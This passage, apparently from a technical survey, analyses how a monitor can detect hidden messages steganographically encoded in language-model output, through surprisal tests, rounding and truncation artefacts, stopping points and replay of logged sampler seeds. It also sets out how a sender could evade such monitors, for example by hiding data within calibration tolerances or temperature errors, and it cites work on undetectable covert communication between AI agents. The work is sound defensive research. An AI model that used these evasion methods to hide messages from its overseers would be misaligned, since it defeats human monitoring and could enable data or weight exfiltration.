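A program that drops rare tokens can be much easier to detect. If the dropped tokens have a combined probability of m at each step, the probability that n tokens of ordinary text include none of them is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 1% when n is about 4.6/m. The monitor can therefore flag any text of that length that contains none of the dropped tokens. This catches every sender who uses the program and writes that much, while wrongly flagging about 1% of ordinary texts.

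Truncation mismatch is a simple example. A sender who truncates less than the server does will eventually write a token the server excludes, while one who truncates more will never write some tokens the server allows. If the sender in the toy model drops d and rescales the other three probabilities, the monitor needs about 90 tokens to detect that d is missing. The centred perplexity test would need about 1,000, because average surprisal falls by only 0.15 bits per token.

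Ding and colleagues attribute the large divergences they measured in Meteor to this kind of shortcut. The published code drops unlikely tokens, rescales the probabilities of the rest, rounds them, removes tokens whose probability rounds to zero, and adds the leftover probability to another token. In their example, a token with a probability of 3% disappears and the most likely token rises from 35% to 38%. A monitor would need about 150 tokens with a gap this size to detect it. The table shows the largest divergence they found at any single step, in bits.

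| Top-p setting | Adaptive grouping | Meteor, unsorted | Meteor, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.068 | 8.28 | 9.01 |
| 0.92 | 0.048 | 5.62 | 4.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.047 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.98 | 0.045 | 1.74 | 0.82 |
| 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.000017 | 0.000017 |

At the worst steps, a single token has more than 6.64 bits of divergence, the total that Stein's lemma requires across a whole text for a 1% miss rate. A narrowing interval can't be the cause, because Meteor starts each token with the full interval. Adaptive grouping has a different problem. It can't divide the tokens into groups with exactly equal probabilities, so its worst steps are similar at every setting.

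Rounding can also make rare tokens too common. Fleshman ran a test, devised by Cao and colleagues, that counts the tokens whose probability under the sender's model is below a very small threshold and compares the count with the number expected from the model's probabilities. The table gives the difference in standard deviations, pooled over three model families. The difference is positive when there are too few rare tokens and negative when there are too many.

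| Source of the text | Below 1 in 65,000 | Below 1 in 17 million | Below 1 in 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding, 12-bit | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |
| Arithmetic coding, 16-bit | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Arithmetic coding, 32-bit | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary sampling, standard software | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |

With 12-bit precision, the smallest possible probability above zero is 1 in 4,096. If a token with a probability of 1 in 4 billion is assigned this minimum, it becomes about a million times more likely. Ordinary sampling should produce fewer than two such tokens in 880,000, so even one in a 1,000-token answer is strong evidence that the answer was not produced by ordinary sampling.

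At 32-bit precision, the test's results are borderline. According to Fleshman, the tokens this version can never produce have a combined probability of about 1.7 in a million on one model, Qwen2.5. By the 4.6/m rule, a monitor would need about 2.7 million tokens to notice that they are missing.

The last row of the table describes a false alarm. The standard sampling routine adds up probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic, so it picks the rarest tokens less often than it should. A monitor that compares the server's output with ideal sampling could therefore flag text with no hidden message, so it should set its thresholds using the server's own sampler.

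### Reused randomness

The sender needs fresh randomness for each token. Suppose a sender writes the message as a binary fraction, uses it to pick a token, and then discards only the bits that the token reveals. In the toy model, token a covers the interval from 0 to 0.60. The first binary digit of a number in this interval can be 0 or 1, so a reveals no bits. If the fraction is 0.3, the sender discards nothing after writing a and keeps writing it. Ordinary text starts with ten a's only 0.6% of the time, so the monitor would need about ten tokens to notice. Meteor avoids this problem by encrypting the bits again each time it uses them.

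Reusing randomness in different texts is harder to notice, because each text alone can look ordinary. If the sender starts every message with the same header and scrambles it with the same key bits, two answers to the same prompt will be identical until the header ends. Two ordinary toy texts agree on any given token with probability 0.60² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.425. A monitor that compares 1,000 answers to one prompt checks 499,500 pairs, so it should flag only pairs whose first 21 tokens match if it wants to keep the chance of any false alarm below 1%. A 32-bit header would be long enough to produce such a match.

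If the prompts differ, the monitor can compare the texts' w values from the probability integral transform instead of their tokens. At matching positions, these values are independent in two ordinary texts but would be correlated if a sender used the same random numbers for both. With the toy distribution in both texts, the correlation would be 1 − (0.60³ + 0.20³ + 0.15³ + 0.05³) = 0.77, and about 25 tokens would be enough to detect it in a single pair. A monitor that compares many pairs needs a stricter threshold and somewhat longer texts.

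Hopper and colleagues rule out this kind of reuse in their security game. The sender keeps a counter, or some other state, and the monitor isn't allowed to make it repeat. They also analyse a version in which the sender and receiver don't need to keep a counter because they calculate a starting value from the opening of each text. For q messages, the chance that two share a starting value is at most

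q(q − 1)/2 × (1/N + c),

plus the monitor's advantage against the function that calculates the values. N is the number of possible values, and c is an upper limit on the chance that two openings are identical. If N is 2³² and c is negligible, the bound reaches one half after about 65,000 messages. If N is 2¹²⁸, it is still only about 10⁻¹⁵ after a trillion. A predictable opening would undo this protection by making c large.

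### Where the text stops

Ordinary sampling ends a text when it draws an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Many encoding schemes instead stop when the message is complete. In *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, for example, the sender stops as soon as the tokens identify the message unambiguously. One of the sample stegotexts from the range-coding paper ends mid-sentence with "The first thing".

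The monitor can detect this by looking up the model's probability of ending the text at that point. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, stopping there adds 13.3 bits of surprisal. A single answer could raise suspicion, even if every token in it follows p exactly.

The total surprisal is also revealing. Even the zero-divergence scheme of Yan and Murawaki stops when the message is complete. If the message has ℓ bits and the text so far has a total surprisal of S bits, the scheme stops after the current token with probability

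min(1, 2^(S − ℓ)).

For a 128-bit message, this is 1 in 256 when S is 120 and 1 when S reaches 128. Nearly every text therefore ends with S near 128 bits, after about 22 tokens on GPT-2. Suppose ordinary answers on a server have a 1-in-200 chance of ending at any particular token. An answer that ends where the scheme predicts then has a likelihood ratio of up to about 200, and three such answers have a combined ratio of up to about 8 million. That would be strong evidence even if the monitor had to consider a thousand possible message lengths.

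Yan and Murawaki note that stopping adds a factor to the text's probability. They leave it out partly because computing it requires the scheme's internal state or details of the language model. But the monitor here has the language model, and for a given message length the factor depends only on the token probabilities.

The usual definitions of security also do not cover this trace. In Hopper and colleagues' security game, the ordinary text always has the length the stegotext would have had. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* likewise only requires that nobody can distinguish outputs of the same length. A scheme can therefore satisfy either definition and still end its text in the wrong place.

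A careful sender can avoid the problem by sampling normally after the message is complete until the model ends the text. Fleshman notes that arithmetic coding, Meteor and Discop could all do this, although the extra tokens would carry no hidden data. The number of texts can also be a clue, because the sender may have to write another if the first is too short for the message. In Fleshman's experiments, 37 of 600 messages needed a second comment. If the sender writes only as many texts as the message needs, counting them can raise a monitor's catch rate above its false alarm rate by at most about 6 percentage points.

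### The tokens behind the text

A model writes tokens, but its readers normally receive a string of characters. The sender might write the tokens "hel" and "lo", and a program that converts the text back into tokens might produce the single token "hello". The monitor then calculates the probability of a token that the sender never chose.

Suppose the sender generates "hel" and then "lo", but the monitor reads the text as the single token "hello". "Hel" has a probability of 0.001, "lo" has 0.5 after it, and "hello" has 0.02. The sender's two tokens then have a total surprisal of 11.0 bits, but the monitor records 5.6. If truncation excludes "hello" but allows "hel", the monitor will flag an impossible token in ordinary text. When Fleshman converted generated texts back into tokens with the same tokenizer, about 99.9% of the tokens matched the originals. Roughly one mismatch per 1,000 tokens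 is too many for a test that should never raise a false alarm. A company can solve this by logging the tokens on the server instead of only the text.

The mismatch is a problem for the receiver too, because a single misread token can make the rest of the message unreadable. Yan and Murawaki describe methods that prevent this by changing the list of candidate tokens before encoding, which also changes q. If the sender never writes a sequence that a reader could split differently, a monitor with the original tokens can check whether such sequences are missing. If they occur once per 1,000 tokens in ordinary text, the monitor needs about 4,600 tokens for a 1% false alarm rate. A monitor with only the text would find this harder, because it can't observe the splits directly.

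### Short keys and unlimited computing

Cachin's prisoners used up one random key bit for every hidden bit. Most real senders share a short key, perhaps 128 bits, and use a pseudorandom generator to expand it into as many bits as they need. This can't give perfect secrecy, because a 128-bit key can produce only 2¹²⁸ different streams, however long they are.

Suppose the monitor knows what the hidden message would be, as a company would if an attacker were sending out its model's weights. With unlimited computing power, the monitor could run the receiver's decoder with every possible key and flag the text if any key produced the expected message. This test would catch every stegotext. In ordinary text, each key produces a given 135-bit string with probability about 2⁻¹³⁵, so the chance that any of the 2¹²⁸ keys does so is less than 1%. At the toy model's maximum of 1.53 hidden bits per token,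 about 90 tokens would carry 135 bits.

A monitor that doesn't know the message could try each key and look for a fixed header, a checksum or readable language in the decoded bits. If the hidden bits are random and fill the text's whole capacity, every key gives an equally plausible result and the search finds nothing.

A monitor testing a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try all 2¹²⁸. A useful definition of security therefore has to limit how much computing the monitor can do.

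### Computational security

Hopper and colleagues introduced such a definition in 2002, based on their detection game. The monitor's advantage in this game is the gap between its catch rate and its false alarm rate. A scheme is secret up to ε if no monitor has an advantage above ε within fixed limits on its running time, the number of texts it requests, and the total length of the messages. Ideally, the advantage is negligible, meaning it eventually falls faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other fixed power of 1/k as the key length k increases.

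The 2009 journal version also lets the monitor look up the exact probability of any ordinary text. A monitor with the model's weights can do this, so the security guarantee still holds against it.

The proof is easiest to follow for their simplest scheme. A keyed function labels each possible piece of text 0 or 1. To send a bit, the sender draws a sample and sends it if the label matches. Otherwise, the sender draws a second sample and sends that, whatever its label. (The sender repeats each bit several times so that the receiver can take a majority vote.) If the labels were truly random, any given piece of text d would appear with probability

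½ p(d) + ½ p(d) = p(d),

with one half for each of the two draws. The scheme would therefore preserve the distribution exactly.

In practice, the labels come from a pseudorandom function, which uses a short key to produce outputs that look random. Anyone with a monitor that detects the scheme can use it to test whether an unknown function is pseudorandom or truly random. They run the encoder with the unknown function, give the resulting texts to the monitor, and copy its output. The texts are real stegotext if the function is pseudorandom and ordinary text if it is truly random. The monitor's advantage therefore can't exceed the best possible advantage against the pseudorandom function, allowing for the extra time to run the encoder.

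The same argument applies to a language model if a pseudorandom generator supplies the scrambling bits and the rest of the encoding is exact. Any efficient test that detected the hidden messages, whether a perplexity test or a neural network, would also break the generator. Cryptographers have tried hard to break the standard generators without success, so a monitor's test is unlikely to do it.

The guarantee doesn't cover errors in the encoding. Fleshman's security bound for one recent scheme adds a separate term for rounding, which is at most 5.2 × 10⁻¹² per token. Over a million messages of 300 tokens each, rounding increases the monitor's advantage by less than 0.002. Basic arithmetic coding has no comparable guarantee. Ding and colleagues point out that its distortion shrinks as the message gets longer, but a longer key doesn't reduce it. Basic arithmetic coding therefore fails the computational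 definition of security even with a perfect generator.

### Small and badly generated seeds

Searching a pseudorandom generator is no harder than trying every seed it might have started from. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, which a monitor could try in about 72 minutes at a million per second. To keep false alarms below 1%, the monitor would need only 39 bits of known message, or about 26 tokens in the toy model.

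A longer seed doesn't help if the sender generates it badly. If a program computes a 128-bit seed from the time in seconds using a fixed formula, a monitor that knows the formula and the year has only about 32 million values to try. Some generators are designed for simulations instead of cryptography, and their future outputs may be predictable from earlier ones. The security proof gives no assurance in these cases, because it shows only that detecting the message is at least as hard as breaking the generator.

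Ordinary text generation often relies on pseudorandom generators. Mächtle, Sander and colleagues show in *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) that someone who has the model can recover the seeds of common samplers from the generated text.

Strong cryptography makes it easier for the sender to avoid detection. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in April 2026 that, under cryptographic assumptions, an auditor can fail to detect a hidden conversation between two AI agents even when the auditor knows their models, protocol and private contexts.

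## Errors in the monitor's reference probabilities

The tests so far assume that the server draws ordinary text from exactly the monitor's reference distribution p. On real servers, the server's distribution differs slightly from p because of rounding, different software, wrong settings or missing input. The average surprisal of ordinary text then differs from its expected value under p, and the longer the text, the more likely the monitor is to flag it.

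### A wrong temperature

Suppose the toy model's server runs at a temperature of 0.9, but the monitor assumes 1.0. The server then draws a, b, c and d with probabilities of 0.636, 0.188, 0.136 and 0.040 instead of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. Under the monitor's p, the average surprisal of ordinary text is

0.636 × 0.74 + 0.188 × 2.32 + 0.136 × 2.74 + 0.040 × 4.32 = 1.45 bits,

which is 0.082 bits below the expected 1.53. In the centred perplexity test, this shift adds up in proportion to the number of tokens n, while the random variation grows only as √n. The average Z is therefore about −0.078√n, and it reaches −3 after

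n = (3 × 1.05 / 0.082)² ≈ 1,500 tokens.

If the monitor flags every text with a Z beyond ±3, its false-alarm rate should be about 0.3% when its reference probabilities are correct. The table shows the false-alarm rates when they are wrong, calculated with the normal approximation.

| Tokens | Average Z of ordinary text | Ordinary texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.8 | about 1% |
| 500 | −1.7 | about 10% |
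| 1,500 | −3.0 | about 50% |
| 5,000 | −5.5 | over 99% |

Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2025) prove in *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection using Finite Sample Concentration Inequalities* that average surprisal drifts in this way when one model scores another's text. The theorem also applies when a model generates text at one temperature and scores it at another.

The same error can hide a message. If a sender on this server uses Huffman coding for 22% of the tokens and samples the rest normally, the average surprisal rises back to 1.53 bits, so the monitor would pass the stegotexts while flagging long ordinary texts. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, which raises average surprisal, and lowered its temperature to 0.89 to cancel the increase. Detectors based on average surprisal then did little better than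 chance.

### The smallest signal the monitor can trust

Call the server's actual distribution p′. At each position, the error shifts the expected surprisal of ordinary text by

b = Σ_v (p′(v) − p(v)) × (−log₂ p(v)).

The monitor doesn't know the average of b over the text, but suppose it knows that this average is at most B in either direction. To keep false alarms at 1% in a test for high surprisal, it should flag a text only if the average surprisal exceeds the expected value by more than

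B + 2.33σ/√n,

where σ is the standard deviation for one token. The second term shrinks as the text gets longer, but the first doesn't. A shift smaller than B could always be the monitor's own error, however much text it reads.

The error can also cancel part of a real signal. If a scheme raises average surprisal by μ, the monitor may measure a rise of only μ − B. It is therefore guaranteed to catch the scheme eventually only if μ is more than 2B. Detection is slow when μ is just above 2B. For a scheme that adds 0.298 bits per token, as Huffman coding did, an uncertainty of B = 0.082 bits raises the required length from about 320 tokens to about 1,600.

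Likelihood-ratio tests have a similar limit, because ordinary text counts as evidence of a hidden message if p′ is closer to the stegotext distribution q than to p. In the toy model, a server accidentally set to temperature 1.1 produces exactly the same distribution as a sender who raises the temperature to 1.1 to hide more bits, so no test of the text can distinguish them.

### Rounding and batch size

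Computers round the result of every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that repeating one matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor (GPU) still gives identical bits every time. This counts against the common explanation that outputs vary because GPUs do many additions at once, in an unpredictable order.

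A server processes requests together in groups called batches, whose size varies with demand. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names varying batch sizes as the largest source of differences between runs. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU programs, called kernels, choose how to divide up their work according to the size of the input. One method splits a long sum into parts, adds up each part separately and then combines the results. A different batch size can change the split, and therefore the rounding, so a customer's token probabilities depend slightly on how many other people are using the server.

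Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between runs of the same prompt, using four models and four types of GPU. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside other prompts and recorded the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at each position. For about 90% of these probabilities, the highest and lowest values differed by less than 0.01 percentage points. For about 1%, the gap reached 5 percentage points. The variation grew with batch size, but hardly changed between GPU types or between the 270-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter versions of one model. It was largest for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

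The logits varied about equally for likely and unlikely tokens. An error δ in one logit changes that token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, so the variation is hard to see in probabilities near 0 and 1. But the monitor adds up surprisals, which change by about (1 − p)δ/ln 2 bits, so the error still affects rare tokens even though their probabilities look stable. With δ = 0.05, a token's probability of 0.001 changes by only 0.00005, but its surprisal changes by 0.07 bits, twice as much as for a token with a probability of 0.5.

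Rounding errors are fairly random and mostly cancel over a long text. If the server's and the monitor's errors follow the same distribution, the remaining average shift is about D(p′||p). In the toy model, independent differences of about 0.05 in each logit would leave a shift of 0.001 bits per token. Ordinary text would then reach three standard deviations after about nine million tokens, compared with 1,500 for the wrong temperature. The shift matters little for a single answer, but a monitor that pools all of a server's traffic would soon detect it.

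The number format also affects the size of the error. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares BF16, a 16-bit format that many servers use, with FP16, which is also 16-bit. The standard deviation of the most likely token's probability was between 0.002 and 0.005 in BF16 and between 0.0003 and 0.0007 in FP16.

### Quantisation and serving software

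Karvonen and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of tokens with each of several server configurations and scored them all with one reference copy of the model. The reference used unquantised weights, a temperature of 1.0, and top-k and top-p truncation. The table gives the average surprisal in nats and the share of tokens that the reference's truncation rule excluded.

| How the server ran | Llama 3.1 8B, surprisal | Llama 3.1 8B, excluded | Qwen3-30B-A3B, surprisal | Qwen3-30B-A3B, excluded |
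|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference settings, vLLM, two GPU types | 0.50–0.51 | 0.04–0.05% | 0.27 | 0.01–0.12% |
| Reference settings, HuggingFace software | 0.51 | 0.05% | 0.27 | 0.24% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.52 | 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.27% |
| 8-bit cache of earlier tokens | 0.53 | 0.29% | 0.28 | 0.40% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.56 | 0.92% | 0.30 | 1.14% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.62 | 0.85% | 0.29 | 0.40% |

Quantising Llama's weights to 4 bits raised average surprisal by about 0.06 nats (0.09 bits), roughly the size of the shift caused by the temperature error in the toy model. An operator who quantises the model to save money but forgets to update the monitor would therefore cause many false alarms.

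The test for impossible tokens needs some tolerance, because even with the right settings, about 1 in 2,000 of Llama's tokens fell outside the permitted set. If these tokens are spread evenly, about 22% of ordinary 500-token answers contain at least one, so a monitor that flagged every such answer would raise too many false alarms to handle.

Qwen3-30B-A3B was much more sensitive to the server's hardware and software. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many smaller networks, called experts. A tiny numerical change can switch a token to a different expert. Some systems also limit how many tokens each expert can take, so the choice of expert may depend on other customers' requests. Karvonen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the mixture-of-experts design or the serving software caused the differences. Average surprisal was 0.27 with both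 serving programs, so a monitor that checked only the average would not have detected the change.

### When the monitor has the wrong context

The monitor may also compute its probabilities from the wrong prompt. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B and compared the answers with those from their own copy of the model. Two of the companies whose answers differed noticeably, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older template for laying out the conversation, with an older system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). This probably explains much of the difference, though the researchers didn't test its effect separately.

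A missing tool result can distort the score more in a single token. Suppose the model looks up a flight and reports that it is "cancelled". Without the airline's reply, the monitor's copy might give that word a probability of 1% and give a high probability to the flight being on time. The word's surprisal is then 6.6 bits, while the expected value is perhaps 0.5 bits. A looked-up number, however, may not distort the score. If the monitor's copy gives all ten digits equal probability, the surprisal of each digit and its expected value are both 3.3 bits, so the centred score is zero.

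Editing has a similar effect. A filter might remove a name, or a program might replace a web link, after the model has finished writing. If the new token has a probability of one in a million, it adds about 20 bits of surprisal. In a 500-token toy text with a standard deviation of 24 bits, four such edits would push an average text past Z = 3. The monitor also scores the tokens after each edit in a different context from the one the model used to generate them.

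The operator can log the model's tokens before any editing, but Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker could log innocent text and send something else. The monitor should therefore score the logged tokens and also check that the permitted edits turn them into the text that was sent.

Speculative decoding saves time by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. The original method corrects for rejected tokens so that the final text follows the large model's distribution exactly, which leaves p correct. Some variants also accept a draft token if its probability under the large model is high enough. Suppose the draft model gives b a probability of 0.30, and the server accepts any draft token with a probability of at least 0.10 under the large model. Then b appears at least 30% of the time instead of 20%. To calculate p′, the monitor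 needs the draft model and the acceptance rule. Karvonen and colleagues sketched a way to do this for one version but didn't test it.

### Copying the server more closely

One remedy is to score the text with the same software and type of GPU that produced it. This requires logging which machine wrote each answer and keeping a spare GPU of every type. The monitor's calculations still won't match the server's exactly, because the server wrote the tokens one at a time in changing batches, while the monitor processes the finished text in one pass.

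Running an up-to-date copy of the server's software is also a security risk, because if an attacker has tampered with the original, the copy may contain the same tampering. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running an older version from before the attack, or a separate program simple enough to check carefully. Both are safer, but their probabilities may match the server's less closely.

Batch-invariant kernels address the rounding problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab released a set of them, and LMSYS built them into SGLang, a widely used serving program. With the same model, software and hardware, the monitor should then get identical results. These kernels are slower because they can't split up sums to suit each batch, which would keep more of the GPU busy. Higher precision also reduces rounding errors, but Fu and colleagues note that storing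 the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 doubles the memory they need. Neither method corrects errors caused by a missing system prompt or a wrong temperature.

### Calibration and what it hides

The monitor can measure the errors instead of removing them. It scores text known to be ordinary and sets the threshold so that it would flag only 1% of that text. Karvonen and colleagues calibrate on text generated on trusted hardware with the agreed settings. Rinberg and colleagues use answers to 500 prompts, about 250,000 tokens in all.

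Calibration only works if the calibration sample contains no hidden messages. If an attacker already controls the server that supplies the sample, the hidden messages become part of the baseline, and later stegotexts look normal. The sample should also resemble the traffic that the monitor will check, because a threshold that suits short chats may be wrong for long answers that depend on tools.

Calibrating on clean text from many different machines can hide a real signal. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues could detect a temperature of 1.1 when they calibrated on the same setup as the server. After they pooled text from several setups, they could no longer detect it with a score based on the random seed, even with 10,000 tokens, though they still could with average surprisal. When they added text from HuggingFace, the 8-bit cache also became hard to distinguish from normal operation.

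They also suggest a simpler method, which is to introduce a small deliberate change, such as a temperature of 1.1, and tolerate anything that looks no worse. This greatly increases what a sender can hide. In the toy model, a temperature of 1.1 raises average surprisal by 0.072 bits. A sender could use Huffman coding for 24% of the tokens without exceeding that, and hide 0.42 bits per token indefinitely. Over a trillion tokens this comes to about 53 gigabytes, compared with less than 3 megabytes under the square-root law for a monitor with an almost perfect p. The sender gains so much because a fixed tolerance per token lets the hidden message grow in proportion to the text. (A monitor that also counted individual tokens could do better.)

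Estimating the temperature from the text has a related problem. Let p_T be the model's distribution at temperature T. Leaving truncation aside, the T that makes the text most probable satisfies

Σ_i s_i = Σ_i Σ_v p_T,i(v) × (−log₂ p_i(v)).

The left side is the text's total surprisal, and the right side is the total that temperature T predicts. The best-fitting temperature therefore makes the centred score zero. Fitting the temperature works well for an honest server sampling at 0.9, since 1,500 tokens determine it to within about 0.03. But it also gives almost every stegotext a score of zero, so the perplexity test no longer detects them.

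Other tests keep some of their power. For the toy model's Huffman stegotext, the fitted temperature is about 1.53. At that temperature, c should appear 19% of the time and d 9%, but each appears 12.5% of the time. Fitting this one parameter reduces the stegotext's divergence from the reference distribution, D(q||p), from 0.081 to 0.028 bits per token, which removes about two-thirds of the evidence. If the operator's logs record the temperature, the monitor should use the logged value instead of fitting one. A fitted temperature of 1.53 on a server that should run at 1.0 is itself a reason to investigate.

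### Most flagged texts may be innocent

These errors matter most when hidden messages are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million 500-token answers, 100 of which hide a message. Assume, generously, that it catches all 100. With the correct p and a threshold of three standard deviations, it also flags about 2,700 ordinary answers, so 96% of its flags are false alarms. With the temperature error from the toy example, it flags about 100,000 ordinary answers, and 99.9% of its flags are false alarms.

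The false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000 for even half of the flagged answers to contain a message. Calibrating the monitor at that rate would take around 100,000 ordinary answers just to observe ten false alarms.

A monitor should report some answers even though they contain no hidden message. For example, Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks prevented the most likely tokens from being sampled, which made some answers switch into Thai or Chinese characters.

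Checking a second answer from each flagged source helps much less if p is wrong. With the correct p, only about 7 of the 2,700 innocent sources would fail again by chance, and nearly all the others flagged twice would be real senders. With the wrong temperature, the second answers have the same bias as the first. About 10,000 innocent sources would fail twice, making up 99% of the sources flagged twice. A missing system prompt could be even worse for a particular customer, whose answers might fail every time.

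## Checking the text against a recorded random seed

The tests so far check whether a text is a plausible sample from the model. If the monitor also has the seed, it can check whether the text is the exact sample that the server should have produced. Because the seed determines the sampler's random numbers, each combination of model, prompt and seed should produce only one ordinary text.

Checking the text against the seed exposes senders who preserve the model's distribution exactly, whom a monitor with only the text and the model can't detect. Their texts have the right probabilities on average over all seeds, but the senders have replaced the random numbers with message bits, so the text has no connection to the logged seed. In the toy model, an independent draw matches the token the seed produces with probability 42.5%, and six tokens in a row all match with probability 0.6%. If all computers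 rounded identically, the monitor could flag every text with a mismatch, and six tokens would be enough to catch over 99% of these senders without any false alarms.

Small numerical differences sometimes make the server and the monitor get different tokens from the same seed. The monitor therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and a sender can try to hide a message among them.

### Replaying the sampler

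Rinberg and colleagues describe how a company could check its own servers. A gateway between the inference server and the customers logs every prompt, output and seed, along with the versions of the model and the code. A separate verification server then picks logged answers at random and checks each one as follows:

1. It runs the prompt and the output through the model in one forward pass, which gives the logits at every position.
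2. It applies the logged temperature and truncation rule.
3. It regenerates the sampler's random numbers for each position by feeding the seed and the position into a hash function, whose outputs look random.
4. It works out which token those numbers prescribe and compares it with the token in the log.
5. If the two differ, it scores how close the logged token came to being chosen.

In the forward pass, the model predicts each token from the tokens the server wrote before it, so one rounding error causes only one mismatch. If the monitor generated the whole answer again instead, the comparison would be useless after the first mismatch. For example, if the server wrote "the cat sat on" and the monitor got "the cat sat beside", the rest of the two texts would differ as well.

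The monitor also has to copy the sampler's details. Rinberg and colleagues note that some software, such as Ollama, doesn't draw a random number when truncation leaves only one possible token. If the monitor's program draws one anyway, it can end up using different random numbers for later tokens, and those tokens will appear not to match.

### Scoring a near miss

For the inverse probability transform, the monitor regenerates the number u from the seed and checks how close it is to the logged token's interval. Suppose u is 0.79 in the toy model. The token should then be b, whose interval runs from 0.60 to 0.80. But if the server's probabilities for a and b had added up to 0.789 instead of 0.80, the server would have written c.

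The score treats this kind of error as a normal distribution centred on u, with standard deviation σ, and measures how much of it falls inside the logged token's interval:

score = log[Φ((F − u)/σ) − Φ((F⁻ − u)/σ) + ε]

F⁻ and F are the ends of the interval, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. With σ = 0.01, the share is 0.84 for b, 0.16 for c, and practically zero for a and d. Token a is the model's most probable token, so a test based on p alone would never flag it, but an honest server using this seed would almost never write it.

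The Gumbel-max trick uses a separate random number for each token. In this example, b wins by a small margin:

| Token | Log probability | Gumbel noise | Sum | Gap to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.51 | −0.50 | −1.01 | 0.60 |
| b | −1.61 | 1.20 | −0.41 | 0 |
| c | −1.90 | 1.45 | −0.45 | 0.04 |
| d | −3.00 | 0.30 | −2.70 | 2.29 |

If the errors in the logits are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, they reverse a gap of Δ with probability Φ(−Δ/(σ√2)). With σ = 0.05, this probability is about 0.3 for c and less than 10⁻¹⁶ for a. Rinberg and colleagues use simulation to estimate a more complete version that accounts for all the leading tokens and the truncation rule.

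Karvonen and colleagues use the gap itself as the score and average it over many tokens. A token that truncation excludes has an infinite gap, so they cap the scores to keep a few extreme values from dominating the average.

### Text from the wrong seed

Karvonen and colleagues generated text with one seed and checked it against another. Such text follows the model's distribution but is unrelated to the seed in the log, so it is a good stand-in for the output of a distribution-preserving sender. The table compares it with text checked against the seed that generated it, using the same software and type of GPU.

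| Model | Surprisal, right seed (bits) | Surprisal, wrong seed (bits) | Tokens matching, right seed | Tokens matching, wrong seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.39 | 0.39 | over 99% | 85% |

Average surprisal is almost the same with either seed, so a perplexity test would not help. The share of matching tokens drops sharply with the wrong seed, although most still match because many tokens have a probability near 1 and are chosen almost regardless of the random numbers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the seed-based score reached an AUC of 0.98 with 30 tokens and 0.9999 with 100, even though the ordinary text came from several hardware setups.

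The score also detected 4-bit versions of the models, with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. It still worked after the temperature adjustment that had made tests of average surprisal fail. Karvonen and colleagues report that the score needs a few thousand tokens to detect 8-bit versions, which Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test often couldn't distinguish from the original.

A sender could hide data in only a few tokens to make detection harder. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault with a similar effect, in which the sampler ignored the probabilities at 1% of positions and picked one of the two most likely tokens at random. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average seed-based score couldn't distinguish this fault from normal variation between machines, but average surprisal could. Counting only the most extreme 0.01% of seed-based scores detected the fault with an AUC of 1.0 using 10,000 tokens.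 The researchers therefore recommend running several scores in parallel.

Another method compares the model's internal activations on the server with the monitor's. In tests, it needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but it can't replace checking the seed, because a sender can write any text, run it through the correct model, and report activations that match perfectly.

### How much the accepted tokens can carry

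Rinberg and colleagues also calculate how much a sender could hide without being flagged. At each position t, the monitor accepts a set of tokens, A_t, whose scores are above a threshold. A choice among |A_t| tokens can convey at most log₂|A_t| bits, so an accepted text can carry at most

Σ_t log₂|A_t| bits.

This limit applies to every encoding scheme and key. A position with only one accepted token contributes nothing. If 2% of positions have two accepted tokens and the rest have one, a 500-token answer can carry at most 10 bits. With perfectly reproducible software, every position would have one accepted token and the limit would be zero.

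The tests covered four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chats, generating up to 500 tokens per answer at temperature 1 with top-k and top-p truncation. Numerical noise left about 2% of tokens undetermined. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens made the results only slightly worse.

The noise can be greater on a commercial service. The researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 5% of the points where answers had been identical so far, they split into two continuations. With Llama-3.1-8B on the researchers' own machine, answers split at only about 0.2% of such points.

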